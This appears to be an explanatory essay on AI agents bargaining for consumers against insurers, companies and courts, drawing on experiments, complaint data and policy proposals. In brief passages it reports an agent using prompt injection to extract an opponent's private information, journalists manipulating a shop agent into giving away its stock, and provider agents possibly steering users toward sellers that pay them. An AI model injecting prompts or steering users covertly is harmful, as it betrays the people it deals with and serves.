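A hard bargainer can also lose by failing to make a deal. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, o3 held its price best but closed fewer sales than average. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit per sale but lost too many sales. GPT-4.1 made the most money overall, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, because it got good prices and closed a good number of deals.

Other models gave in too easily. Buyers' agents with a generous budget settled early, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. Agents with smaller budgets got considerably larger discounts on the same products. A user might therefore do better by giving the agent a lower limit than their real one, at the risk of missing some acceptable deals.

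Agents have also failed to use obvious leverage. In Project Vend, an experiment Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15 online, and Claude didn't accept. Claude models have improved a great deal since then. But Claude failed because it didn't recognise a good offer, and telling an agent with that weakness to negotiate more politely or aggressively wouldn't help.

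In Liang and Xu's study, agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations but took about three rounds on average, while theoretically ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. With the penalty for delay included, this wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus. The most capable models found more valuable deals than the weakest but took more rounds. In consumer disputes, a few extra rounds may take only seconds, so the loss would be smaller unless a person has to approve each offer.

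### Patience and strategy

Some research suggests that users have considerable influence over how well their agents bargain, although Project Deal might suggest they have little. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School and colleagues ran an open competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated with each other 182,812 times in scenarios that included job contracts and leases. Liang and Xu report that the strategy in the instructions was one of the main influences on the results. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra in which different people instructed the same model, and the results differed a lot from person to person.

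The likely explanation is that these experiments varied different things. Project Deal's participants mentioned a preferred style in a short interview, while the competitors in Vaccaro's experiment wrote whole strategies to try to win. If strategy matters this much, companies have an advantage because they can reuse well-tested instructions with every customer.

Patience had the largest effect in Liang and Xu's experiments. They told the agents how much value each side would lose with every round of delay. These settings explained 90% of the variation that the experiment was designed to produce in the split. Model capability, the strength of demand and who made the first offer together explained the other 10%.

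The standard theory of bargaining, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, predicts a large effect of this kind. Two sides take turns to make offers, and the deal is worth less to each of them after every rejection. The side that makes the first offer gets a share of

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁ × d₂),

where d₁ is the fraction of the deal's value that this side keeps after waiting one round, and d₂ is the fraction the other side keeps. If both keep 99%, they split the surplus almost evenly. If the policyholder keeps only 90% because she needs the money soon, and the insurer keeps 99%, her share falls to about 9%, even though she makes the first offer and bargains perfectly.

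The policyholder's agent could act as if she were more patient than she is. Liang and Xu point out that a user can set an agent's patience separately from how much delay would hurt the user, and that a good setting noticeably raises the payoff. But the best setting depends on the agent's role and model. Both sides in the experiment also knew each other's stated patience and had no reason to doubt it. An insurer with the policyholder's medical file may know that she has another scan next month, which would give it reason to doubt that she can wait.

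### How much carries over to a dispute with a company?

These studies provide little direct evidence about compute because they mainly compare different models, not two users of the same model who can afford different amounts of inference. We therefore can't use them to estimate how strongly spending affects the result, which is the r of the contest function. An insurer that rents the same model as the policyholder and has it reason ten times as long might gain a lot or almost nothing.

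Many of the models are also out of date. GPT-3.5 was already old when Zhu and colleagues tested it, and even Opus 4.5 is now a year old. Newer results are coming. On 5 December, Yale highlighted a study of five leading models, but Newsroom America's article about it, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), doesn't name the models or the winner.

Project Deal was a friendly market among colleagues who would see each other at work the next day. One colleague asked for an agent that wouldn't haggle, hoping to make a good impression on the others. Most items cost less than a restaurant meal, and nobody had trained an agent to exploit the others. A company, by contrast, may never meet the customer, and its systems handle the same kind of negotiation every day. Those systems could learn to recognise a weak agent from its replies and offer it less.

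Hostile tactics have already appeared in negotiations where people had more reason to win. In one of Vaccaro's negotiations, an agent used prompt injection to try to make its opponent reveal private information, according to 凤凰网. Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. If this tactic worked on the policyholder's agent, the insurer could learn the lowest settlement she would accept.

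Companies' agents can be manipulated too. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at the Wall Street Journal talked an AI agent running a shop into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Customers can't count on such weaknesses lasting, because a company that loses its stock this way will probably limit what its agent can give away.

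The most important difference may be what happens if the two sides don't agree. In Project Deal, a seller who disliked an offer could keep the item or wait for another buyer. The policyholder's alternative to settling is to continue her appeal, and the value of that alternative limits what even an excellent negotiator can achieve.

Suppose she has an even chance of winning the $2,000, and continuing the appeal would cost her $100 in time and the insurer $200 in staff and compute. If they continue, she expects to gain $900 and the insurer expects to lose $1,200. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both. The agents are bargaining over the $300 difference, so a gap of 17 percentage points between a good and a bad negotiator is worth about $51. If she used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 and lost 2.7 points, she would get about $8 less.

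If her agent finds a record that raises her chance of winning to 60%, the range moves up to between $1,100 and $1,400, and she gains $200 even with no better negotiating. But if she can't continue at all and the insurer knows it, the insurer loses nothing by refusing to settle. However well her agent negotiates, the insurer has no reason to offer her anything, where an even split of the original range would have given her $1,050. In disputes like this, an agent helps more by strengthening the case, or by making a further appeal affordable, than by negotiating well.

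An agent trying to lower an internet bill may save more by finding a cheaper rival than by using a better negotiating model, since it can then switch or use the rival's offer as leverage. But if there is only one provider in the area, or the price is take-it-or-leave-it, neither search nor negotiating skill will help much.

Skill matters more when the bargaining range is wide. When people negotiate over a used car, a salary or a house, the range can be thousands of dollars. If it is $10,000, a 17-percentage-point swing is worth $1,700, which would justify paying for a better agent for a month.

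### Is a weaker agent better than none?

None of these experiments compares people who have a weak agent with similar people who bargain alone. Haiku users made fewer deals than Opus users, but many might have sold nothing without an agent. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for the service, which is some evidence that they valued it. But they were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to let AI trade for them, so the figure could be much lower elsewhere.

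Vaccaro expects capable models to give professional negotiating skill to people who have neither the time to learn it nor the money to hire a negotiator, but warns that the advantage could go to those who already have the most resources if they are the main users of the best agents. Both could happen at once. The policyholder might get $500 more than she would have on her own, while a richer patient gets $800 more.

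The main danger is that a weak agent agrees to something worse than no deal. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the best models. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers' agents exceeded the user's budget and some offered more than the retail price.

A little arithmetic helps to judge how serious this is. Let q be the share of deals that hurt the user, G the average gain from the others and L the average loss from a bad one. The agent is worth using, before its cost, if

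(1 − q) × G > q × L.

If q, the share of deals that are bad, is 19.2%, the user is better off without the agent only when the average bad deal loses more than about 4.2 times what the average good deal gains. If q is 0.6%, the threshold rises to about 166 times. This calculation assumes that every bad deal falls on the user, which makes the agent look worse than it should. A weak agent is therefore probably safe for returning a pair of shoes, but not for signing a two-year lease with a large penalty for leaving.

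Users can prevent many of the bad deals without a better model. Liang and Xu recommend software that checks whether a contract is profitable before a weak agent accepts it. A consumer could similarly use a spending limit enforced by the payment system, plus a rule that the user must approve anything above a certain amount. These limits should be enforced outside the model, since Zhu and colleagues' agents overspent despite being told not to exceed the budget.

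People who don't use agents may also lose out. If most customers start to haggle, a company might raise its list prices to leave room for discounts, and anyone who still pays the list price would be worse off. A weak agent would then look better than no agent partly because having no agent had become more expensive.

### Matching agents, fixed prices and bargaining norms

A marketplace could reduce inequality by giving both sides the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its four markets. This removes the gap in model quality but doesn't guarantee an even split. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the buyer got 40% of the surplus when both sides used OpenAI's models and 70% when both used Alibaba's, so the marketplace's choice of model would favour buyers or sellers as a group. The insurer would still have better instructions and more information. And a company that has paid for a stronger agent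 would have little reason to join a market that doesn't let it use that agent.

A marketplace could go further and have one agent serve everybody. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four simulated settings where people shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did better with one shared agent than with a separate agent for each user. Separate agents sometimes stalled, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. But these users broadly wanted to cooperate, whereas the policyholder and her insurer disagree about who should pay $2,000. She would need a strong reason to trust an agent that also worked for the insurer.

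Charging every customer the same fixed price removes haggling, so a customer with a poor agent pays no more than one with an excellent agent. It also makes prices easier to compare between shops. The seller still chooses the price, so this protects customers only if they can buy elsewhere. A fixed payment schedule could do something similar for insurance claims, but the two sides could still argue about whether a particular scan was medically necessary.

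A well-designed auction can also make bargaining skill matter much less. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, for example, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. A cheap agent can do that as well as an expensive one if it knows how much its user values the item. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that markets of AI agents could make inequality worse, and considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly among the agents. But richer people can still bid more, and an auction doesn't help someone in a dispute with a single company.

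Developers could also agree on norms for how their agents bargain. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms for advice on this. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how far it should distrust its opponent, and wants agents to be sceptical but not paranoid. Anthropic declined to comment on the consultations, and the details come from people familiar with its thinking.

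Anthropic has also explored having users provide a signed document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. This could help the insurer check that the policyholder authorised her agent to accept a settlement. The document would have to leave out her lowest acceptable figure, or the insurer would have no reason to offer more.

A norm works badly if only one side follows it. The cooperative agents in Project Swap gave up books their users preferred, while tougher agents did slightly better. If the policyholder's agent aims for a fair outcome and the insurer's agent aims only to pay less, she may get a smaller payout because her agent was willing to compromise. Norms against deception or prompt injection seem easier to defend than a general duty to compromise, because they forbid tactics that leave honest users worse off.

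It is also unclear who would enforce such norms between agents from different developers. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, and prefers dividing powers among different institutions. Baronchelli also asks whether people harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach somebody with the authority to put it right. A policyholder whose agent has settled for too little would need somebody who can reopen the deal, which neither her agent's developer nor the insurer's could normally do.

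## Can agents remove the advantage institutions draw from time and expertise?

Institutions get their way in many cases because people never challenge their decisions. In 2024, insurers selling plans through HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace, refused about 85 million claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, or 0.3%, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed refusals, so appeals overturned about one in every thousand refusals.

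Many of the other refusals were probably correct, and insurers sometimes paid later because the clinic filed a new claim. But many patients also don't know their options. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. A personal agent could tell them about this right in seconds and then write the appeal. It could do so even if the insurer's own AI were much better, so everyday disputes are the best case for agents as a counterbalance.

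### Sludge

Behavioural economists use the word sludge for friction, often deliberate, that benefits a company at its customers' expense. One example is the subscription trap, which is easy to enter but hard to leave. Page (2026), in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, describes a journalist who subscribed to the New York Times online in 2017 and then found that he could cancel only by phone. He never did, and the payments stopped only when his credit card was stolen and he had to cancel it.

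Hidden fees also exploit people's limited time. A buyer who first sees a fee on the payment page may pay it to avoid starting again with another seller. Long contracts work because almost nobody reads them. Page cites a study of 48,154 visitors to 90 software companies, in which at most 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least one second.

Challenging these practices is mostly a threshold contest, since a cancellation request that meets the contract's terms is valid however capable the company's AI is. Insurance refusals are more mixed. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as missing information or a duplicate claim, for 25% of the refusals in KFF's data, and an agent could fix many of those. Another 13% were for services the policy excluded, and a better letter is unlikely to reverse them. The largest category, at 36%, was "other". Only 5% were for lack of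 medical necessity, like the policyholder's refused scan. Her appeal depends on a reviewer's judgement as well as the right paperwork, so the insurer's better AI could matter more to her than to most patients.

### The economics of one disputed charge

Suppose a company wrongly adds a $40 service fee to a bill, and customers who contest it get a refund 80% of the time. Contesting is then worth $32 on average. If contesting takes two hours of searching and waiting on hold, and the customer values that time at $20 an hour, it costs $40, so paying the fee makes more sense. An agent might need five minutes of the customer's attention and 50 cents of compute, which together cost just over $2.

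For the company, the fee stops being profitable once the share of customers who contest it reaches

a* = V / [w × (V + P) + c + L].

As in the insurance calculation, V is the amount at stake, w is the customer's success rate, P is the penalty and c is the handling cost. The new term, L, is the future profit the company loses, on average, because some of the customers who contest the fee also leave.

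If handling a dispute costs $15 in staff time and 5% of customers contest the fee, the company keeps $37.65 of each fee on average. If agents raise that share to 60%, it keeps $11.80. The table shows the share at which it would keep nothing.

| How the company handles disputes | Share of customers who must contest |
|---|---|
| Staff, at $15 per dispute | 85% |
| AI, at $1 per dispute | Still profitable if everyone contests |
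| AI, and a quarter of those who contest leave, each taking $100 of future profit | 69% |
| AI, and a $50 penalty for each dispute the company loses | 55% |

The cost of handling disputes deters a company most when the fee is small. If staff handle disputes at $15 each, a $10 fee becomes unprofitable when 43% of customers contest it. But if AI handles them for $1 each, the company would profit from either fee even if everyone contested it. Agents would still win refunds for the people who use them. As with the refused scan, though, ending the practice requires a penalty or customers who are willing to leave. If everyone contests, a penalty of only about $9 for each dispute the company loses would wipe out the profit on the $40 fee.

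### Do complaints and appeals written with AI succeed more often?

The best evidence comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator that passes consumers' complaints to financial companies and records how they respond. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran an AI-text detector on 1.13 million complaints from 2015 to 2024. The share that AI had probably written or edited rose from almost zero before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024. Companies gave some form of relief for 49.3% of these complaints, compared with 39.9% for those probably written without AI.

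People who use AI may differ from those who don't. To allow for this, Shin and colleagues used two features of each complainant's area that predict AI use: internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. They estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The method works only if those features don't affect relief in some other way, and the researchers found no sign of such an effect in complaints from before ChatGPT. They also found that people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief.

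Three experiments suggest that part of the gain comes from presentation. Participants acting as complaint handlers rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, from 1 to 7. When ChatGPT edited the complaints without changing the facts, ratings rose by about 0.3 points in two experiments and by 0.17 in the third, where the edited complaints were no longer than the originals.

Whether this gain will last depends on why it occurs. If handlers reject muddled complaints because they can't follow them, everyone can benefit from clearer writing. If they treat polished writing as a sign of a determined customer, the advantage will shrink as more people use AI. The data end when only a tenth of complaints showed signs of AI, and they don't cover how companies have adapted since.

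An agent can improve the content of a complaint as well as its wording. Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database* summarises research by Charlotte Haendler and Rawley Heimer on nearly two million complaints, in which consumers whose complaints succeeded received $1,470 on average. Consumers with higher incomes and more education did better, partly because they were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents. An agent could prompt anyone to do these things, provided the allegation is true and the documents exist.

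Evidence on insurance appeals is weaker. Claimable, a startup that charges $50 a case, drafts appeals with AI and sends them to insurers, and sometimes to executives, politicians and journalists. About 4,000 patients had used it by April 2026, and about three in four won, according to a Bloomberg report that Awesome Capital's *3rd player enters AI arms race* (2026) summarises. That is more than twice the success rate in KFF's marketplace data. But patients overturn more than 80% of the refusals they appeal in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people, according to Healthcare Dive. Without data on similar patients who appealed on their own, nobody can tell how much of Claimable's success comes from the AI, the publicity or the choice of cases.

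### People representing themselves in court

In US federal courts, AI appears to have helped many more people start a case, but there is little sign that it makes each case more likely to succeed. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Cases involving somebody without a lawyer rose from an average of 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022 to 41,490 in 2025, and from about 11% of all cases to 16.8%. Another 29,323 had followed by May 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

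Almost all the growth came from people bringing cases, mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the initial complaint is a large part of the work. The share barely changed in more complex areas such as patents. Shah and Levy also checked 1,600 complaints for AI-generated text and found it in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everyone got the tools at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

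Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. The share that settled rose from 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Because there were many more cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. More people are therefore getting something from the courts, although some defendants may pay a small sum just to end a case.

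In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) flagged complaints whose style suggested AI, using a test that combined even sentence lengths, vocabulary typical of AI and a wide range of words. Flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 for the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Flagged complaints also won less often, but only 47 of them reached a clear judgment, too few to show a real difference.

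These results are consistent, because flagged complaints made up about 18% of the finished cases that Cohen-Sasson compared, so their higher dismissal rate would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 points. The style test may also flag careless users more often than careful ones, since a draft that someone has checked and rewritten may no longer sound like AI.

Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to justice. AI now helps people write a complaint that a court will accept for filing. They must then answer motions, produce evidence and argue against a professional lawyer, and the chatbot that drafted the complaint may not help with the rest. An agent that follows the whole case might do better, but most of these cases began before such agents were common.

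The growth in lawsuits also doesn't come mainly from the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards.

### Benefits, prices and cancellations

The effect of agents on benefit claims has been argued about more than measured. Sharp and colleagues suggest that publicly provided agents could look for benefits people are entitled to but haven't claimed. But they warn that if governments redesign services around agents, people without an agent could find it harder to claim benefits.

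One discouraging sign in the court records is that the share of Social Security plaintiffs without a lawyer fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Many of these cases are about disability benefits. The plaintiffs have to find a legal error in a decision the agency has already made, and AI may help less with that than with telling their own story.

Better appeals also can't change who is eligible. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* examined second-stage appeals over GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, from 2020 to 2025. Few succeeded, and by 2025 about half of the unsuccessful appeals involved uses that regulators had not approved.

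A shopping agent could prevent some disputes by checking the full price at ten sellers before its user buys anything. This could matter even where each search takes only a few minutes. Page cites the economist Peter Diamond's result that small search costs can, under some conditions, let companies charge monopoly prices. There is little measured evidence yet on how much agents save shoppers or how often they manage to cancel a subscription. An agent that can use a browser but not a phone still couldn't cancel the journalist's subscription.

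### Invented citations and robot lawyers

Language models sometimes invent court cases that look real. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because their brief in a suit against the airline Avianca cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. People without legal training are less likely to notice such errors. AI-flagged complaints contain more citations, but the cited cases may not all exist. Shah and Levy plan to measure invented citations in future work.

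Products that promise too much are another danger. DoNotPay began by helping people contest parking tickets and later advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers. An order finalised in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. Today's models are far better than the ones behind either case, but customers still can't easily judge whether a legal argument is sound, and a missed deadline or a false statement can leave them worse off than if they had never complained.

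### How institutions respond

Institutions are automating too. In a survey of 93 US health insurers, 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks that included approving treatment in advance, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*. That figure doesn't show how many insurers let AI refuse a claim. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* notes that many wrongful refusals stand partly because confusing letters discourage people from appealing. An agent that explains these letters would remove that obstacle.

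Other institutions add steps to the process. The CFPB received just over 150,000 complaints about credit reports in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. It attributes the increase to several overlapping causes, including credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that act for consumers. In February 2026 it added three pages that people have to click through before they can complain, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). The pages tell people to take credit-report errors to the credit reporting company first. In June the bureau began requiring people who open an account to verify both an email address and a mobile number. It is also considering a category that would let companies return complaints from users who appear to be "abusing" the process.

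The credit reporting companies had blamed bots for a flood of meritless complaints. National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* replies that the bureau offered no evidence of widespread abuse and no way to tell abuse from genuine grievances. The bureau's figures are consistent with both views. The companies closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025, an increase of about 60%. By the law center's count, complaints doubled in that time. A smaller share of complaints succeeded, but many more people got a correction. The comparison is rough because companies did not all define such relief the same way.

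Steps that only a human can complete restore some of the institution's old advantage. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, a 15-minute check costs $5. That wouldn't stop them from contesting the $40 fee, but it would make a $5 fee not worth contesting, so the company could safely charge it again. People without their own mobile phone may not be able to get through the check at all.

Institutions can also limit how much they accept. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed to new stories in 2023, when AI-written work helped push submissions to about five times the usual number. Federal courts can't stop accepting new cases, but they charge $405 to file one.

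Sellers can respond by charging customers different prices for the same goods. In late 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers to buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one shop, a dozen eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79 depending on the shopper (Manchon, 2026, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*). Instacart said the differences came from random tests that used no personal data, and soon ended the tests. A company that did use personal data could charge more to customers who never compare prices or complain. One customer's agent couldn't detect this from a single price, but agents that shared what their users paid could repeat the volunteers' experiment every day.

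### A better deal or an arms race?

Health care already shows signs of an arms race. A report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute found that AI was reducing paperwork for individual organisations but not lowering the health system's total costs, and might be raising them. Pennic (2026), in *The AI Arms Race*, attributes this to more requests for approval, more complex billing and more correspondence between insurers and providers. Patients eventually pay for much of that work through their premiums, so they can end up worse off even when their own appeals succeed.

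The courts show a similar pattern. Shah and Levy counted the entries that lawyers, litigants and judges added to a case's official record in its first 180 days. Between the years before ChatGPT and mid-2025, the average rose from 16.9 to 23.3 in self-represented cases, and from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where both sides had lawyers. The number of self-represented cases also grew, so the total entries in those cases rose by 158% per court. Cases were not taking longer to finish, so the courts were coping, at least until the end of 2025.

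Agents may not be able to remove this advantage for long, because courts can't easily expand to handle more cases. Only Congress can add permanent federal judges, and current guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges or to a new lower court that relies mostly on AI. They also point out that the institution may be the one to fall behind. A government agency that can't expand its legal staff could build up a backlog, and people who need its decisions would wait longer.

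Private companies bear the cost too. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that the law firm Fisher Phillips found a 49% rise in employment lawsuits by people without lawyers in 2025. If that makes employers more careful, workers who never sue will benefit. But employers also have to pay to defend against weak claims, which they can't avoid by behaving better.

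People get a better deal where the decision-maker is quick and usually right. In the $40 fee example, the company contests every dispute because it keeps the money one time in five. If customers with a valid complaint won 98% of the time, fighting each dispute would cost the company slightly more than an immediate refund, even with cheap AI. It would have no reason to fight and little reason to charge the fee. Where decisions are slow or unpredictable, both sides gain from sending more documents, and cheaper AI lets them do so.

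### Could agents settle disputes privately?

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that agents could make many formal disputes unnecessary. Krier builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people affected by each other's actions could strike private deals if bargaining were easy. Suppose a household would pay $10 to keep a diesel truck off its street, and a detour would cost the driver $4. Both gain if the household pays the driver $7 to take the detour. But if it takes an hour to find each other and agree, neither will bother.

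Agents could negotiate in a moment. In one of Krier's examples, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child sets a price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and a delivery company's agent either pays or chooses another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition and name one price for all of them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically in digital markets.

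Easier bargaining doesn't settle who has to pay whom. The household pays if the driver has a right to use the street, and the driver pays if the household has a right to clean air. Krier accepts that this initial assignment of rights affects who ends up richer, and leaves it to law and democratic politics. A poor farmer might also sell a right to a factory cheaply because the family needs cash now. To reduce inequality in bargaining, Krier proposes publicly funded agents, similar to public defenders, or a basic allowance of compute.

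In a comment on the essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog, one reader objected that a world of contracts for everything might still favour the rich, because they would have better agents. In the bargaining experiments, weaker agents usually got somewhat worse deals, which supports this concern. A basic allowance would guarantee everyone an agent, but not an equally good one.

Secrets are a further problem that faster communication doesn't solve. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation secret, and it isn't certain that a deal would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Each side has a reason to misstate its valuation, so some good deals fail.

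For groups, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept from a developer, and software combines the answers into one offer at a common price. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating. But if everyone must agree and everyone receives the same amount, the most reluctant homeowner sets the price and could gain by asking for more. Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim, which would discourage exaggeration, but somebody would need the power to collect the tax.

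Another reader of the essay pointed out that some friction is useful because overcoming it shows that a person is serious. If AI removes the effort, recipients learn less from a complaint or appeal, just as employers learn less from job applications when they all look competent. So far, the court data only weakly support this objection, since the mix of outcomes hardly changed as filing became easier.

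Krier's system also depends on courts. If the delivery company's agent agrees to a fee and the company doesn't pay, somebody has to enforce the agreement.

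## Who controls a personal agent, and where is it allowed to act?

An agent can win a refund or find a better price only if it works for its user and has access to the business involved. Even a capable model doesn't guarantee either condition. The company that provides the agent may earn money from the sellers it recommends, and a shop, bank or insurer may refuse to deal with it. In September 2026, for example, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from shopping on its site.

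### How a capable agent can fail its user

Suppose the policyholder wins her appeal and then asks the same agent to find her a better insurer. The agent's provider had no reason to want her to lose the appeal. But if insurers pay the provider a fee for each policy it helps sell, it earns nothing when she keeps her current insurer, and it may earn more from some insurers than others. The provider could profit without telling her anything false, for example by having the agent list the highest-paying insurer first or leave out a cheaper one that pays no fee.

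Meta's plan to charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale creates a conflict of this kind. Kapoor and colleagues analyse such conflicts by asking whom an intermediary represents, whose interests it advances, and how far it determines what the two sides can do. A good lawyer represents one client and advances that client's interests. Large platforms alternate between serving buyers and sellers, take a share for themselves and set most of the rules. eBay, for instance, prohibits users from exchanging contact details, which would let them trade without it, and looks for attempts to do so. Platform agents could give these companies even more influence, because people who leave the whole search to an agent will rarely look at the alternatives themselves.

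The provider also learns a great deal about its users. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* (October 2026) warns that agents are ideal for surveillance pricing, which uses personal data to estimate the most each customer will pay and sets the price accordingly. A shop has to guess a customer's limit from past behaviour, but users often tell their agent the exact figure. If a parent lets an agent spend up to $400 on a pushchair that normally sells for $320, a seller who learns this limit can ask for $390.

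How serious this is depends on what providers share with sellers. Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations out of advertising may not cover using them to set prices. An agent can also make surveillance pricing harder by checking the price while logged out or at ten other shops.

A provider can also change the service after people have come to rely on it. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* reports that two customers have filed a proposed class action alleging that the AI company Perplexity sells fixed-term contracts and then sharply cuts the service partway through without notice. This is only an accusation, but anyone who rents an agent runs the same risk. For example, an insurance appeal can take months, and the provider may weaken the agent handling it before the appeal is over.

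### The case for agent advocates

Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to dominate unless somebody intervenes. The big platforms already have billions of users, data on how those users work, and large AI investments to recover. An agent advocate would instead run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could read a social media site and pass on the useful parts without exposing the user to tracking, or combine several messaging services in one group chat. It could also help organise users with a common grievance, work that few people now find worth the effort.

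Kapoor and colleagues propose three remedies, one of which is broad access to compute and to capable models that no platform owns. A small company could build an advocate on a rented closed model, but the model's owner might later compete with it. Open weights reduce that risk but don't remove it, since Meta and Google are unlikely to license future models to agents that draw revenue away from their platforms. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democracies to develop public models. They also want affordable compute, because models that run on a personal device may not be good enough for some time.

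Another remedy is a set of open standards. Each agent would carry a credential stating what it can do and who is responsible for it, and perhaps certifying that it owes its user loyalty. Shared protocols would let agents from different developers communicate. Independent clearinghouses, similar to payment networks, would monitor transactions for fraud, collusion and prompt injection, and let people seek redress. A user could also tell an agent to deal only with agents of about the same ability. That would help in an open market, but the policyholder can't choose which agent her insurer uses.

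The last is market regulation. Platforms have a strong incentive to obstruct advocates, so competition authorities could forbid platforms to block agents from their websites, or require them to provide a software interface for authorised agents.

Kapoor and colleagues take several objections seriously. Platform agents may be more convenient and secure, since the large companies have better engineers and more data. Hundreds of millions of people already prefer the platforms' chatbots to the alternatives. A company that builds a loyal agent today will also be tempted to earn money from sellers, or may sell itself to a platform. They answer that agents can fall anywhere between platform agents and advocates, and that moving some way towards advocates is still worthwhile. Open weights help with the temptation to earn money from sellers, because a disappointed user could take the same model to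 another company. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, whoever owns it.

### Do competition and reputation keep providers honest?

The case against intervention is that providers would lose customers if their agents were disloyal. Six large companies released personal agents within a few months in 2026, so users had alternatives. Colville, who supports intervention, accepts that the risks are lower where people can easily switch.

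Let k be the extra commission the provider earns by steering one purchase, q the chance that the user notices and leaves, and L the future profit from that user. Steering pays if

k > q × L.

The average Muse purchase is over $200, so an extra commission of 5% would bring in about $10. If a user is worth $200 in future profit, steering is profitable unless more than 5% of users leave each time. If a user is worth $1,000, that threshold falls to 1%. Project Deal suggests that the share who leave could be very small, since people with the weaker agent thought their deals were just as fair.

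Reputation can deter steering even if users notice nothing, because a journalist or consumer group may notice. Instacart ended its price tests soon after volunteers exposed them. But exposure has to be likely and costly. Suppose steering brings in $50 per user each year, and each year there is a one-in-five chance that an investigation reveals it and drives away 30% of users. If each user is worth $200, the expected loss is only $12 per user. If each is worth $1,000, the expected loss rises to $60, and honesty becomes more profitable than steering.

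It is also hard to detect when a provider favors sellers that pay it. A tester could send the same request through several agents and compare the results, but a poor recommendation might come from a bad search rather than a hidden fee. To tell the difference, the tester would need to know which sellers pay the provider, and how much. Requiring providers to publish these fees would therefore make competition work better.

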